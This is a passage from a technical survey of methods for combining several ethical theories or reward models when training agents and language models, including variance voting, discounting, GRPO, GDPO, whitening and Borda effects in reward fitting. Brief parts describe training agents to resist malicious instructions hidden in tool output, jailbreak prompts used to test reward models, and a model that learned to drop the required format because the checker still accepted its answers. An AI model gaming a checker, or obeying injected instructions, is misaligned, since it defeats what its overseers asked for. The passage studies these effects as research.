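|---|---|---|
| News favors theory 1: go up | 5 | 1 |
| News favors theory 1: go down | 4 | 4 |
| News favors theory 2: go up | 1 | 5 |
| News favors theory 2: go down | 4 | 4 |

Suppose the news will raise one theory's credence to 60 percent. The rule then requires the agent to go up in both cases. If theory 1 is correct, there is a 60 percent chance that the news will favor it, so the plan's expected score under theory 1 is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4. The expected score under theory 2 is also 3.4. Going down in both cases scores 4 under either theory. The agent can therefore be certain, before the news arrives, that it is following the worse plan, whichever theory is correct.

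The comparison never involves weighing a point on one theory's scale against a point on the other's. This makes it a strong argument against the rule, whose supporters say that comparisons between theories are meaningless and so can't reject it on that ground. Gustafsson recognizes that the link between the news and the choice is artificial, and he gives a more complex case without it.

He argues that other methods that avoid comparisons between theories, including variance normalization, have the same problem. If the agent rescales each choice separately, it always follows the theory with more credence when there are only two options, so it goes up in both cases, as it would under the rule. If it instead used a single rescaling for both possible choices, the theories in this example would get equal weight per point, and the agent would go down.

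Before hearing the news, an agent could also decide to go down and stick to that plan afterward. This would work, but the agent would have to abandon the rule when it chooses, because by then the theory with more credence recommends going up.

### An agent that keeps changing its mind

Under variance voting, the measured spread of each theory's scores depends on the agent's own behavior. Ecoffet and Lehman give an example in which this feedback prevents training from ever settling.

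The agent has equal credence in two theories and first chooses between two routes, left and right. Left is worth 0 under theory 1 and 100 under theory 2, and right is worth the reverse. Each route leads to a second choice, where the same action is better under both theories. The variances that Ecoffet and Lehman report imply that, on the left route, the worse action is worth 4 points less than the better one under theory 1 and 20 points less under theory 2. On the right route, these differences are swapped.

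Suppose the agent currently goes left. At the first choice, each theory's scores have a variance of 2,500. At the second, the variance is 4 for theory 1 and 100 for theory 2, so the averages across the two choices are 1,252 and 1,300. Variance voting therefore gives theory 2's points slightly less weight. Its vote for left is about 1.39, while theory 1's vote against left is about 1.41, so the agent switches to the right route. There the variances are reversed, theory 1 has slightly less weight, and the agent switches back.

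Each theory loses influence when the agent takes the route that theory favors, because its scores vary more in the choice that follows. The extra variation comes entirely from an action that both theories reject and the agent never takes, like the doomsday option. If the designer removed that action from both routes, the theories would tie.

Neither route dominates the other, so this isn't the kind of waste that occurs in the guard problem. But the agent's behavior after training would depend on when training happened to stop. The danger may be small in practice. Ecoffet and Lehman report that the variances converged in all their experiments, and they had to construct this case to show that convergence can fail.

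They suggest letting the agent choose its route at random. If it takes each route half the time, the two theories have the same average variance and their votes tie, so the agent has no reason to change. If it started going left more often, theory 2's variance would increase, which would shift the vote back toward right.

Ecoffet and Lehman outline a training method, Variance-PG, for finding such a policy. It gradually raises the probability of actions with high vote totals and lowers the probability of the rest. They expect it always to reach a stable result if training is perfect, but they did not test it. They object to drawing a theory by lottery because the agent would eventually press a doomsday button. That objection applies less here, because training would push the probability of an action with a very low vote total toward zero. Fixing each theory's spread in advance, as Cotton-Barratt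 and colleagues recommend, would also stop the cycle and leave the agent's behavior predictable once the designer had chosen a way to break ties.

### Value systems with different time preferences

So far, the value systems have either valued later points as much as earlier ones or all discounted later points at the same rate. There is no obvious reason why their rates should match. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, mentions a household robot that serves a married couple, Alice and Bob, who may well differ in patience.

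His main example is about procrastination. Each day, an agent can work or play. A day of play is worth 0.5 points to one value system, which gives most weight to today because its discount factor is 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3 points to the other, which has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two values.

| Plan | Value of the play | Value of the work | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
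| Work forever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the next day the agent faces the same table and makes the same plan again. It ends up playing forever, which has the lowest sum of the four plans.

Playing forever is a poor plan by the combined evaluation the agent uses every day, but it isn't dominated, because the value system that favors play ranks it first. Better forecasts don't solve this either. If the agent knows it will play every day from tomorrow on, playing today is worth 1.00 in total, while working today and then playing is worth 0.80. Sarsa, which removed the pointless lie, would therefore teach this agent to play forever.

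### Why no fixed reward works

Pitis proves that this problem is general. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier events. He shows that when value systems can have different discount factors, no way of combining their Markovian rewards into a single Markovian reward meets all of the following conditions.

- The combined preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for choices involving risk.
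- The agent's preferences today about tomorrow's actions match its preferences when tomorrow comes. This is called dynamic consistency.
- If every value system is indifferent between two prospects, so is the agent.
- The method works for any set of value systems that are individually consistent, and every value system can affect the result.

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that, under the first and third conditions, the combined value is a weighted sum of the individual values, with weights that don't change from state to state. Now suppose two plans begin with the same action today. The first value system assigns them equal value from tomorrow onward, but the second assigns one of them a value higher by D. Let w₂ be the second system's weight.

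Both plans give the same rewards today, so they differ only in their future rewards. If we discount the second system's preference at its own rate and then apply its weight, the difference between the plans is w₂ × γ₂ × D. If we combine the values first and then discount at the agent's rate, γ, the difference is w₂ × γ × D. Dynamic consistency requires these to be equal, so γ must equal γ₂. The same argument, applied to two plans between which only the second system is indifferent, shows that γ must also equal γ₁. In the procrastination example, γ would have to equal both 0.5 and 0.9.

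The result does not apply if all the value systems have the same discount factor. A designer could assign the same factor to every ethical theory, but that would misrepresent any theory with a different view of how much the future matters. The conditions are also open to dispute, and Pitis notes that philosophers and economists have debated dynamic consistency in particular.

### What the agent has to remember

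His solution keeps the conditions but lets the weights depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies each value system's weight by that system's discount factor and divides it by the agent's discount factor. The agent has to remember only one running number for each value system, not the full history. If the discount factors never change, it only has to count the steps.

In the procrastination example, we can set the agent's own factor to 1. Both weights start at 1 and fall after a day to 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. A second day of play is now worth 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, while a day of work is worth 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27. The agent plays once and then works forever, as it planned.

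The drawback is that the first day's preferences determine everything that follows. After ten days, the weight of play relative to work has fallen to about 0.3 percent of its initial value. Any ethical theory that heavily discounts the future would lose weight in the same way if it were combined with one that discounts the future less. Pitis considers this a strong reason not to insist on dynamic consistency over long periods, since people's preferences change and they shouldn't be bound by their ancestors' plans.

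He offers two ways to loosen it. The first is to reset the weights periodically, which would make the agent in the example play again after each reset. The second, which he calls historical discounting, mixes the inherited weights with fresh ones at every step. He tests historical discounting on a version of the example in which the agent comes to value occasional play instead of constant play over the first ten steps. With 90 percent of the weight on the inherited values, the agent plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step. By the standards of the first day, this sequence is worth 3.105, compared with 3.200 for strict consistency and 2.635 for an agent that ignores its earlier weights.

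Pitis leaves open how to choose the agent's own discount factor, which he calls a normative question. He warns against settling it by adopting whatever seems to work. The choice affects behavior under historical discounting because a lower factor makes the inherited weights larger relative to the fresh ones. If the agent mixes the inherited and fresh weights equally after the first day of the original example, play's weight is about 78 percent of work's when the agent's factor is 0.9 and about 71 percent when it is 0.5.

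## Training language models on several reward models

Developers usually score a language model's answers with reward models, which are functions learned from human or AI judgments, or with simple programs that check, for instance, whether a final answer is correct. They rarely write ethical theories out as reward functions. Training may combine a helpfulness score with scores for harmlessness, accuracy or length. The action is usually a whole answer, so a compromise action is an answer that does not rank first on any of the scores.

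### Adding the rewards, then normalizing

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used training method in which the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often between 4 and 16, and each answer gets a total reward. Training then makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. An answer's advantage is the number that sets the direction and strength of this change.

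As Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, explain, developers with several rewards generally add them up first. For answer j,

R(j) = w₁ × r₁(j) + w₂ × r₂(j) + …

GRPO advantage of j = (R(j) − the group's mean R) / the group's standard deviation of R

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards and w₁ and w₂ their weights. Every answer in the group has the same mean subtracted and the same divisor, so the answers keep the order that the weighted sum gives them. For any one prompt, GRPO therefore ranks answers exactly as reward averaging does, and it is just as sensitive to each reward's scale.

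### Normalizing each reward first

Liu and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, reverse the order. Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward within the group and then adds the results:

GDPO advantage of j = w₁ × (r₁(j) − mean of r₁) / (standard deviation of r₁) + w₂ × (r₂(j) − mean of r₂) / (standard deviation of r₂) + …

A last step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts, so that they don't grow as the designer adds rewards.

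Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. The first answer earns neither reward, and the second earns one or both.

| Total rewards of the two answers | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages, before the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

GRPO pushes a model equally hard toward an answer that satisfies one reward and an answer that satisfies both, while GDPO pushes twice as hard toward the answer that satisfies both.

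GRPO and GDPO agree when the rewards are in direct conflict. Suppose every answer in a group earns exactly one of the two rewards. Every answer then has a total of 1, so GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. GDPO does the same at equal weights, because the two normalized rewards are exact opposites and cancel, although Liu and colleagues suggest that it would still tell such answers apart.

An experiment comparing GDPO with GRPO trained small language models to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for correct format. Over five runs with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy was 32.8 percent with GDPO and 30.2 percent with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7 percent with GDPO and 76.3 percent with GRPO. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports a similar result. When its two reward signals were added at their original scales,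 the one with more variance dominated, and accuracy peaked early and then gradually declined. Normalizing each signal separately kept accuracy at its peak.

Other groups soon adopted GDPO. *Decomposer* (2026) uses it to train a model that turns music into computer programs, and *APE* (2026) uses it to improve prompts for image generators. But a small preprint, *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026), found mixed results when it compared GDPO with GRPO on tool calling with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. On held-out prompts, GRPO scored slightly higher with two rewards (0.479 against 0.474) and with four, while GDPO scored higher with three.

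Nearly all of these experiments combine rewards for accuracy, format and length, which are not ethical outlooks. A developer who rewards both correctness and brevity wants both, and does not suspect that either is the wrong thing to value. The experiments can show how a formula for combining rewards treats competing scores, but not whether it handles moral disagreement well.

### Full weight for a tiny difference

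GDPO divides each reward by its spread among the answers to one prompt, so it is close to variance voting with the spread measured separately for each decision. Like that version of variance voting, it does not account for how much is at stake in a decision. The following made-up scores show this.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.79 | −0.29 |
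| Cautious | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Refusal | 0.10 | 1.00 | −1.13 | −0.25 |

GRPO reinforces the detailed answer most strongly. Under GDPO, only the cautious answer becomes more likely, although neither reward ranks it first. It scores 0.20 lower than the detailed answer on helpfulness and 0.02 higher on harmlessness, which is a poor trade if all three answers are safe. The GDPO advantages would be the same if the gaps between the harmlessness scores were ten times as large, with scores of 0.67, 0.87 and 0.97.

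Olaleye and colleagues show that, in general, if we treat the measured means and standard deviations as fixed, GDPO maximizes a weighted sum of the rewards. On each prompt, reward k has the weight wₖ/σₖ, where σₖ is its standard deviation on that prompt. The less a reward varies, the more each point of it counts. A reward that doesn't vary at all has no influence, but even the slightest variation gives it its full share.

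This matters little for rewards of 0 or 1, because their standard deviation in a group of four answers is always 0.50 or 0.58 unless all four score the same. But learned reward models give continuous scores, which can differ by any amount. In one of Olaleye and colleagues' experiments, the length reward stayed between 0.61 and about 0.76 for every answer that earned it, and they suspect that GDPO wasted training on those small differences.

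Small differences are also more likely to be noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by the spread makes the updates noisier on prompts where the reward hardly varies. The proof covers GRPO with a single reward, but GDPO does the same division for each reward. However, *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) finds that the division speeds up learning, most clearly in the middle of training. Liu and colleagues also found that GRPO without it never learned the required format in the tool-calling task.

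### Easy rewards crowd out hard ones

Equal spread doesn't give rewards equal influence on the finished model, because some are much easier to earn. Liu and colleagues trained models on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The length reward is easier to earn. Under both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly the full length score within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy fell. Accuracy then recovered, more so under GDPO.

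Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, exceeded the length limit. The rate changed clearly only when the weight was 0.25. The model's priorities therefore did not shift steadily with the weights, which makes the weights harder to interpret as credences.

Making the length reward conditional on correctness worked better. The model then gained nothing from short wrong answers. The next table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

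| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the ordinary length reward, both methods made the model less accurate. Only GDPO with the conditional length reward improved accuracy, and its answers still exceeded the length limit far less often than the original model's. Once the length reward was conditional, lowering its weight also had a steady effect.

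Wang, Chen and colleagues (*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, 2026) change the weights during training instead. They measure how close each reward's average is to its maximum, as a fraction s, and multiply its weight by (1 − s)^γ, where the designer chooses γ. If s is 0.95 for format and 0.40 for correctness, then with γ = 1 the multipliers are 0.05 and 0.60, so the weight on correctness grows twelvefold relative to the weight on format. In mathematics experiments with two or three rewards, this method gave higher accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, though each setting had only one training run.

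The idea suits rewards for skills, where a nearly perfect average means little is left to learn, but it could be risky for a moral constraint. If a model obeys a safety rule 98 percent of the time, the rule's multiplier is 0.02, and the remaining violations have almost no effect on training unless they become more common. Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not require a reward to stay high once the model has learned to earn it.

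### Thresholds and middling answers

A conditional reward can also determine whether a compromise wins. Under this rule, reward k contributes zero unless reward l reaches a threshold t. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness have equal weight, but helpfulness counts only when harmlessness is at least 0.5. These scores are again made up for illustration.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Plain sum | Sum with threshold at 0.5 | Sum with threshold at 0.65 |
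|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Partial | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The plain sum selects the full answer. A threshold of 0.5 selects the partial answer, which is neither the most helpful nor the most harmless, and a threshold of 0.65 selects the refusal. The designer's choice of threshold therefore matters at least as much as the weights.

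The rule also requires that the conditional reward never be negative. If helpfulness can be negative, an unhelpful answer can score higher by failing the harmlessness test, because its helpfulness score is then not counted. With a threshold of 0.5, an answer that scores −3 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness totals −2.5. An answer that scores −3 and 0.4 totals 0.4, so it ranks higher even though it is equally unhelpful and slightly more harmful. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem because their length reward is always 0 or 1.

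Olaleye and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 2, a language model released in 2023, had already used a threshold rule to combine separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The condition can also be a range. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) trains models to describe images and rewards a description for good writing only if its length is within set limits relative to a reference description.

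Their work also shows a compromise, but only in a model's average results. They found that rewarding image descriptions for being useful in answering questions about the image encourages long, noisy descriptions, while rewarding success in side-by-side comparisons favors fluent but generic ones. They used GDPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on accuracy, coverage and writing quality together. It scored lower on a question-answering test than a rival of the same size built for usefulness (75.0 against 82.6), but far higher in side-by-side comparisons (−3.8 against −50.6).

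### Rewards that move together

Conditional rewards are correlated with the rewards they depend on. For example, if an answer earns points for format only when it is correct, a wrong answer loses both rewards. Reward models could also be correlated because developers trained them on similar data.

When a designer adds normalized rewards that are correlated, the total includes their shared variation once for each reward. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1, format has a weight of 0.3, and their correlation is 0.8. The total's covariance with each reward, a measure of how closely the two move together, is that reward's weight plus the other's weight times the correlation. This is 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.24 for accuracy and 0.3 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.10 for format, so the total follows format almost as closely as it follows accuracy, even though format has less than a third of the weight.

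Whether this is a distortion depends on what the weights mean. Olaleye and colleagues point out that if each weight only sets how much a point of reward is worth, correlation needs no correction. If a weight of 0.3 is supposed to limit the influence of everything the format reward measures, the plain sum exceeds that limit. If the weights are credences, a designer who adds two reward models that express nearly the same view, and gives each the full credence that view deserves, doubles the view's influence. The designer can prevent this by dividing the credence between the two models.

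### When a correction reverses a reward

Olaleye and colleagues study an automatic correction they call WAS-PO. It applies whitening, a statistical transformation that makes the rewards uncorrelated, before adding them. With two rewards, this can give one a negative weight, so training pushes the model to score worse on it.

Let the normalized rewards be A₁ and A₂, with weights a and b, where a is the larger, and let their correlation be ρ. We can rewrite the weighted sum in terms of what the rewards share and how they differ:

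a × A₁ + b × A₂ = (a + b)/2 × (A₁ + A₂) + (a − b)/2 × (A₁ − A₂)

If the rewards are highly correlated, A₁ + A₂ varies a lot and A₁ − A₂ hardly varies. Whitening evens this out by dividing the first part by √(1 + ρ) and the second by √(1 − ρ), which greatly magnifies the difference. Since A₂ enters the difference with a minus sign, its final weight is

(a + b) / (2√(1 + ρ)) − (a − b) / (2√(1 − ρ))

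The reward with the smaller initial weight ends up with a negative weight exactly when the correlation ρ between the two rewards exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²), where a and b are the initial weights. This threshold is about 0.55 for initial weights of 1 and 0.3, and 0.8 for weights of 1 and 0.5. With equal weights, the sign cannot reverse. At initial weights of 1 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.98, the final weights are 2.94 and −2.01.

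Olaleye and colleagues trained a model on grade-school mathematics with weights of 1 for accuracy and 0.3 for format. The format reward counted only for correct answers, so the two rewards were almost identical at first. Over 500 steps and three runs, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13, while accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81. Under GDPO, both rewards rose to 0.86.

The model had learned to give correct answers without the requested format. Such an answer is dominated, because a correct answer in the right format scores the same on accuracy and higher on format. A weighted sum avoids dominated actions only if every weight is positive, and whitening produced a negative weight that no one had chosen. The failure also depended on the program that checked accuracy, which accepted the last number in an unformatted answer, so the model could drop the format without lowering its accuracy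 score.

With three or four rewards, whitening caused no such collapse, and WAS-PO reached higher training rewards than GDPO. Its accuracy on new prompts was no better than GDPO's with three rewards and about 0.03 lower with four. The evidence comes from one small model, and none of the rewards measured safety or came from a learned reward model. But the condition for two rewards is a mathematical result, and it would apply to a lightly weighted safety reward that closely tracked a heavier one. Olaleye and colleagues advise against whitening a safety reward unless something keeps its weight from becoming negative.

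### Correcting the strength but not the direction

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, take correlation into account in a way that cannot reverse a reward. They keep GRPO's numerator, the weighted sum minus its mean, and change only the divisor:

CorrGRPO advantage of j = (R(j) − the group's mean R) / √(the sum of all pairwise correlations between the rewards)

The sum includes each reward's correlation with itself, which is 1. For two rewards, the divisor is √(2 + 2ρ), so the advantages are smaller on prompts where the rewards agree and larger where they conflict. All answers to a prompt have the same divisor, so the method ranks them exactly as GRPO does. It changes how strongly each prompt affects training, but it cannot create or remove a compromise within one prompt.

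One experiment by Hu and colleagues comes closer than most to a conflict of values. They trained models to complete a user's task with software tools while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the tools' output. The models received one reward for completing the task and another for resisting the attack. An agent that does nothing can earn the second reward but not the first.

They then tested a 7-billion-parameter model on a benchmark it had not trained on. Before training, the model completed 65 percent of tasks that involved no attack. It completed only 30 percent after GRPO and 60 percent after CorrGRPO. On a combined measure of usefulness and security, it scored 47.9 percent with CorrGRPO and 31.4 percent with GRPO. The advantage was much smaller for an 8-billion-parameter model (58.6 against 57.4 percent), which scored slightly lower with CorrGRPO than with GRPO on tasks like those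 in training. Since both methods rank the answers to a prompt identically, the different outcomes must come from the size of the updates. Two agents trained on the same rewards and weights can therefore balance caution and usefulness quite differently.

### When a vague reply wins

The methods described so far add up the rewards or rescaled versions of them. A designer can also transform each reward first, so that a one-point gain counts more when the reward is low than when it is high. This can determine whether a bland answer scores higher than a one-sided one.

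Suppose a user asks a risky question and the model can answer fully, refuse or reply vaguely. The scores below are invented, and a score of 0 means the reply is as good as a chosen reference reply. The last column adds the scores after applying log(sigmoid(x)) to each, where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Plain sum | Sum of log-sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
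| Full answer | 3 | −3 | 0 | −3.10 |
| Refusal | −3 | 3 | 0 | −3.10 |
| Vague reply | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.95 |

Plain addition ranks the vague reply last, and no choice of weights can rank it first. On each reward, the reply scores only 42 percent of the way from worst to best, and a middle option can rank first only if its two percentages add up to more than 100. Adding the log-sigmoids of the scores ranks the vague reply first, because raising one score from −3 to −0.5 adds about 2.07 to the total, while lowering the other from 3 to −0.5 subtracts only about 0.93.

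Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive this function from how reward models are trained. Developers typically show people pairs of answers and fit the scores so that sigmoid(score of X − score of Y) is the probability that a person prefers X to Y. If "good" means preferred to the reference, the sigmoid of an answer's score minus the reference score is the probability that the answer is good. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given answer, the product is the probability that the answer is good in both respects. In the example, that is about 14 percent for the vague reply and 4.5 percent for each of the others.

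The Nash bargaining rule also multiplies, and it favors balanced options for the same reason. Both rules sacrifice some average score. A coin toss between the full answer and the refusal has an expected score of 0 on each reward, better than the vague reply's −0.5, but every user would get a reply that is bad in one respect. The vague reply is preferable if the designer cares more about each reply being acceptable in both respects than about average scores. If the two rewards stood for rival ethical theories, only one of which could be right, it would be less clear why a reply should have to satisfy both.

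The result also depends on the reference reply. If the references were 3 points better, every score in the table would be 3 points lower, and the full answer and the refusal would win, with totals of −6.70 against −7.06. For scores far below the reference, the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line, so the method behaves like plain addition. Whatever the reference, a better score raises the transformed total, so the method never selects a dominated answer.

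Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the method with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They counted an answer as a success if a separate, larger reward model scored it above the original model's median on both. Adding transformed scores gave more successes than the best weighted sum of raw scores, both when they trained a model and when they picked the best of many sampled answers. Compared with plain addition, it also produced more answers with similar scores on the two rewards and fewer with one score far above the other.

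Measuring scores relative to a reference was essential. In a test on helpfulness alone, applying the log-sigmoid without a reference did worse than using the raw scores. Fitting a reward model to comparisons determines only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt, so the zero point is arbitrary and can vary from prompt to prompt.

Balanced scores are the closest these experiments come to evidence of compromise, but they don't show whether an answer was a compromise, because an answer with similar scores on both rewards may also be the best available on one of them. A bland answer can also come from training on a single reward. When Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a model on raw harmlessness scores alone, it often told users to consult a doctor, a therapist or a lawyer. Such replies look like a compromise between helping and refusing, but the model was trained only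 for harmlessness, and the harmlessness reward model scored them highly.

To tell the two apart, researchers would need to count how often the answer with the highest combined score is not the highest-scoring answer under any single reward model. None of these studies reports that count, nor do Dubey and colleagues, and a search found no study that does. The data would be easy to collect. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues sampled up to 191 answers per prompt and ranked them by combined score, so they had already computed both scores for every answer.

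## Training one reward model on people who disagree

When a developer adds up several reward models, anyone can inspect the formula and its weights. Many developers instead pool choices from a large group of people and fit a single reward model to them. The fitting procedure determines how much each person's values count, and the resulting model can favor a reply that nobody ranked first.

### How pooled choices become one score

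The Bradley–Terry model is the usual way to fit a reward model to pairs of replies. It takes the sigmoid of the first reply's reward minus the second's as the probability that a rater prefers the first. If the rewards are equal, that probability is 50 percent, and if the first reply's reward is higher by 1, it is 73 percent.

The reward model treats raters' choices as noisy reports of one shared set of values. If 60 percent of raters always prefer reply X and 40 percent always prefer reply Y, the data look the same as if everyone slightly preferred X and often chose carelessly. If these are the only two replies, the gap between their fitted rewards is about 0.41 in both cases.

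Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They prove that when there is hidden context, the fitted rewards rank replies by Borda count. Under this voting rule, each voter gives a reply one point for every reply they rank below it.

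The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any reply any score. It also adds a small penalty for large rewards so that there is always a single best fit. Without the penalty, each reply's predicted share of wins at the best fit equals its actual share. A reply's predicted share rises with its reward, so the replies that win more comparisons have higher rewards. The penalty adds a term that also rises with the reward, so the order stays the same.

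### A compromise that depends on the other replies

Suppose half the raters rank four replies in the order A, M, D, B, and the other half rank them B, M, D, A.

| Reply | Points from the first half | Points from the second half | Total | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| M | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.53 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.53 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

M wins, although it is nobody's first choice. The raters split evenly on every pair except M and D, where they all prefer M, so M's whole advantage comes from including D, a filler reply that would never win. Without D, the replies A, M and B tie at 2 points each.

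Changing the filler can change the winner. If we replace D with a slightly worse copy of A that every rater ranks just below A, A wins with 4 points to 3 each for M and B. Developers often use a language model to generate the replies that raters compare, so what that model tends to write can decide whether the reward favors a compromise. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, cite work by Procaccia and colleagues showing that reweighting the comparisons can protect the result against near-copies.

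The winner doesn't depend on how good M is. Each half might value its favorite at 100 points and M at either 95 or 5. The choices, and therefore the fitted rewards, would be the same in both cases. Reward averaging would treat the cases differently, but pooled choices don't show how close M comes to anyone's favorite.

### Percentiles instead of stakes

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a reply's Borda count is its average percentile across raters, where its percentile for each rater is the percentage of replies that the rater likes less. If no rater ranks two replies equally, every rater's percentiles have the same spread. Pooled fitting therefore resembles variance voting applied to a single decision, with ranks in place of scores. It has the same two weaknesses: it ignores how much is at stake for each rater, and its result depends on which replies are being compared.

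Their example of ignored stakes is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users lose 1 point from seeing this information and 20 percent gain 20 points. Users would gain an average of 3.2 points from seeing it, but 80 percent of them prefer responses without it, so the reward model learns to leave it out.

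Ignoring intensity can also be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and percentiles limit those people's influence. The fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility when deviations from each reply's average utility are independent across replies and follow the same distribution, provided that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. But no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from choices alone, even with unlimited data.

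In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) propose recording how long each choice takes. In a standard psychological model of decisions, people choose faster when the difference in value between the options is larger. Their method therefore gives quick choices more weight, and they prove that it recovers the average preference even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice. On an existing dataset of choices between payments at different times, the method matched a version given the raters' decision threshold in advance, while a method using only the choices remained biased.

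The proof assumes that all raters need the same amount of evidence before they decide. But some people are more cautious than others, and long replies take longer to read, so response time is an imperfect measure of how much someone cares. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems. They also note that the standard datasets for training language models do not include response times.

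### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one dataset

Hidden context can also be the standard that raters apply. In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, half of the comparisons record which reply is more helpful and honest, and the other half which is more harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

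| Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model's results fell between those of the other two, but it still preferred the harmful reply a quarter of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to the Borda effect, because harmful replies to jailbreak prompts are often very helpful in the narrow sense.

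Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that raters, or the standards they applied, disagreed. Predicting a range did not help by itself. The two versions they tested preferred the harmful reply 30.5 and 32.1 percent of the time. When they judged each reply by a score near the bottom of its range, the rates fell to 20.3 and 13.4 percent, and agreement about helpfulness stayed above 66 percent. This method favors replies that neither standard scores very badly, so it could also favor bland replies, but the experiment did not measure this.

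### Ranking a reply above one that everyone prefers

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward fitting against two conditions from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers X to Y, X gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rewards produce that ranking whenever the reward model can.

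Under the assumptions of the Borda result, a reward model that can give any reply any score meets the first condition, because a reply that everyone ranks above another collects more points. Ge and colleagues study the more restricted linear reward models, which score each reply by a weighted sum of a fixed list of features. They prove that Bradley–Terry fitting and a broad family of similar methods can violate both conditions with these models, even if every rater supplies a complete ranking and a linear reward could represent each rater's ranking exactly.

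The next example adapts their proof. Four replies differ in detail and warmth, both measured relative to reply C. Sixty percent of raters value detail and warmth equally, and the other 40 percent want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth. Raters compare every pair among these four replies and two more, a copy of A and a copy of B, each with 0.01 less detail than the original.

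| Reply | Detail | Warmth | Majority's score | Minority's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.28 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

Everyone prefers C′ to C, but C has the higher reward. The groups split 60 to 40 over A and B, over B and C, and over A and C, so the best fit spaces the rewards for A, B and C almost equally. Detail rises in equal steps from C to B to A and warmth does not, so nearly all the weight goes to detail. The unanimous preference for C′ has little effect because C and C′ are so similar that the model gives each a nearly 50% chance of being preferred, whatever the weights.

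The fitted reward equals about 0.02 times the majority's score minus 0.24 times the minority's. No one chose to give the minority's values a negative weight, but that weight is the only reason C can rank above C′, which dominates it.

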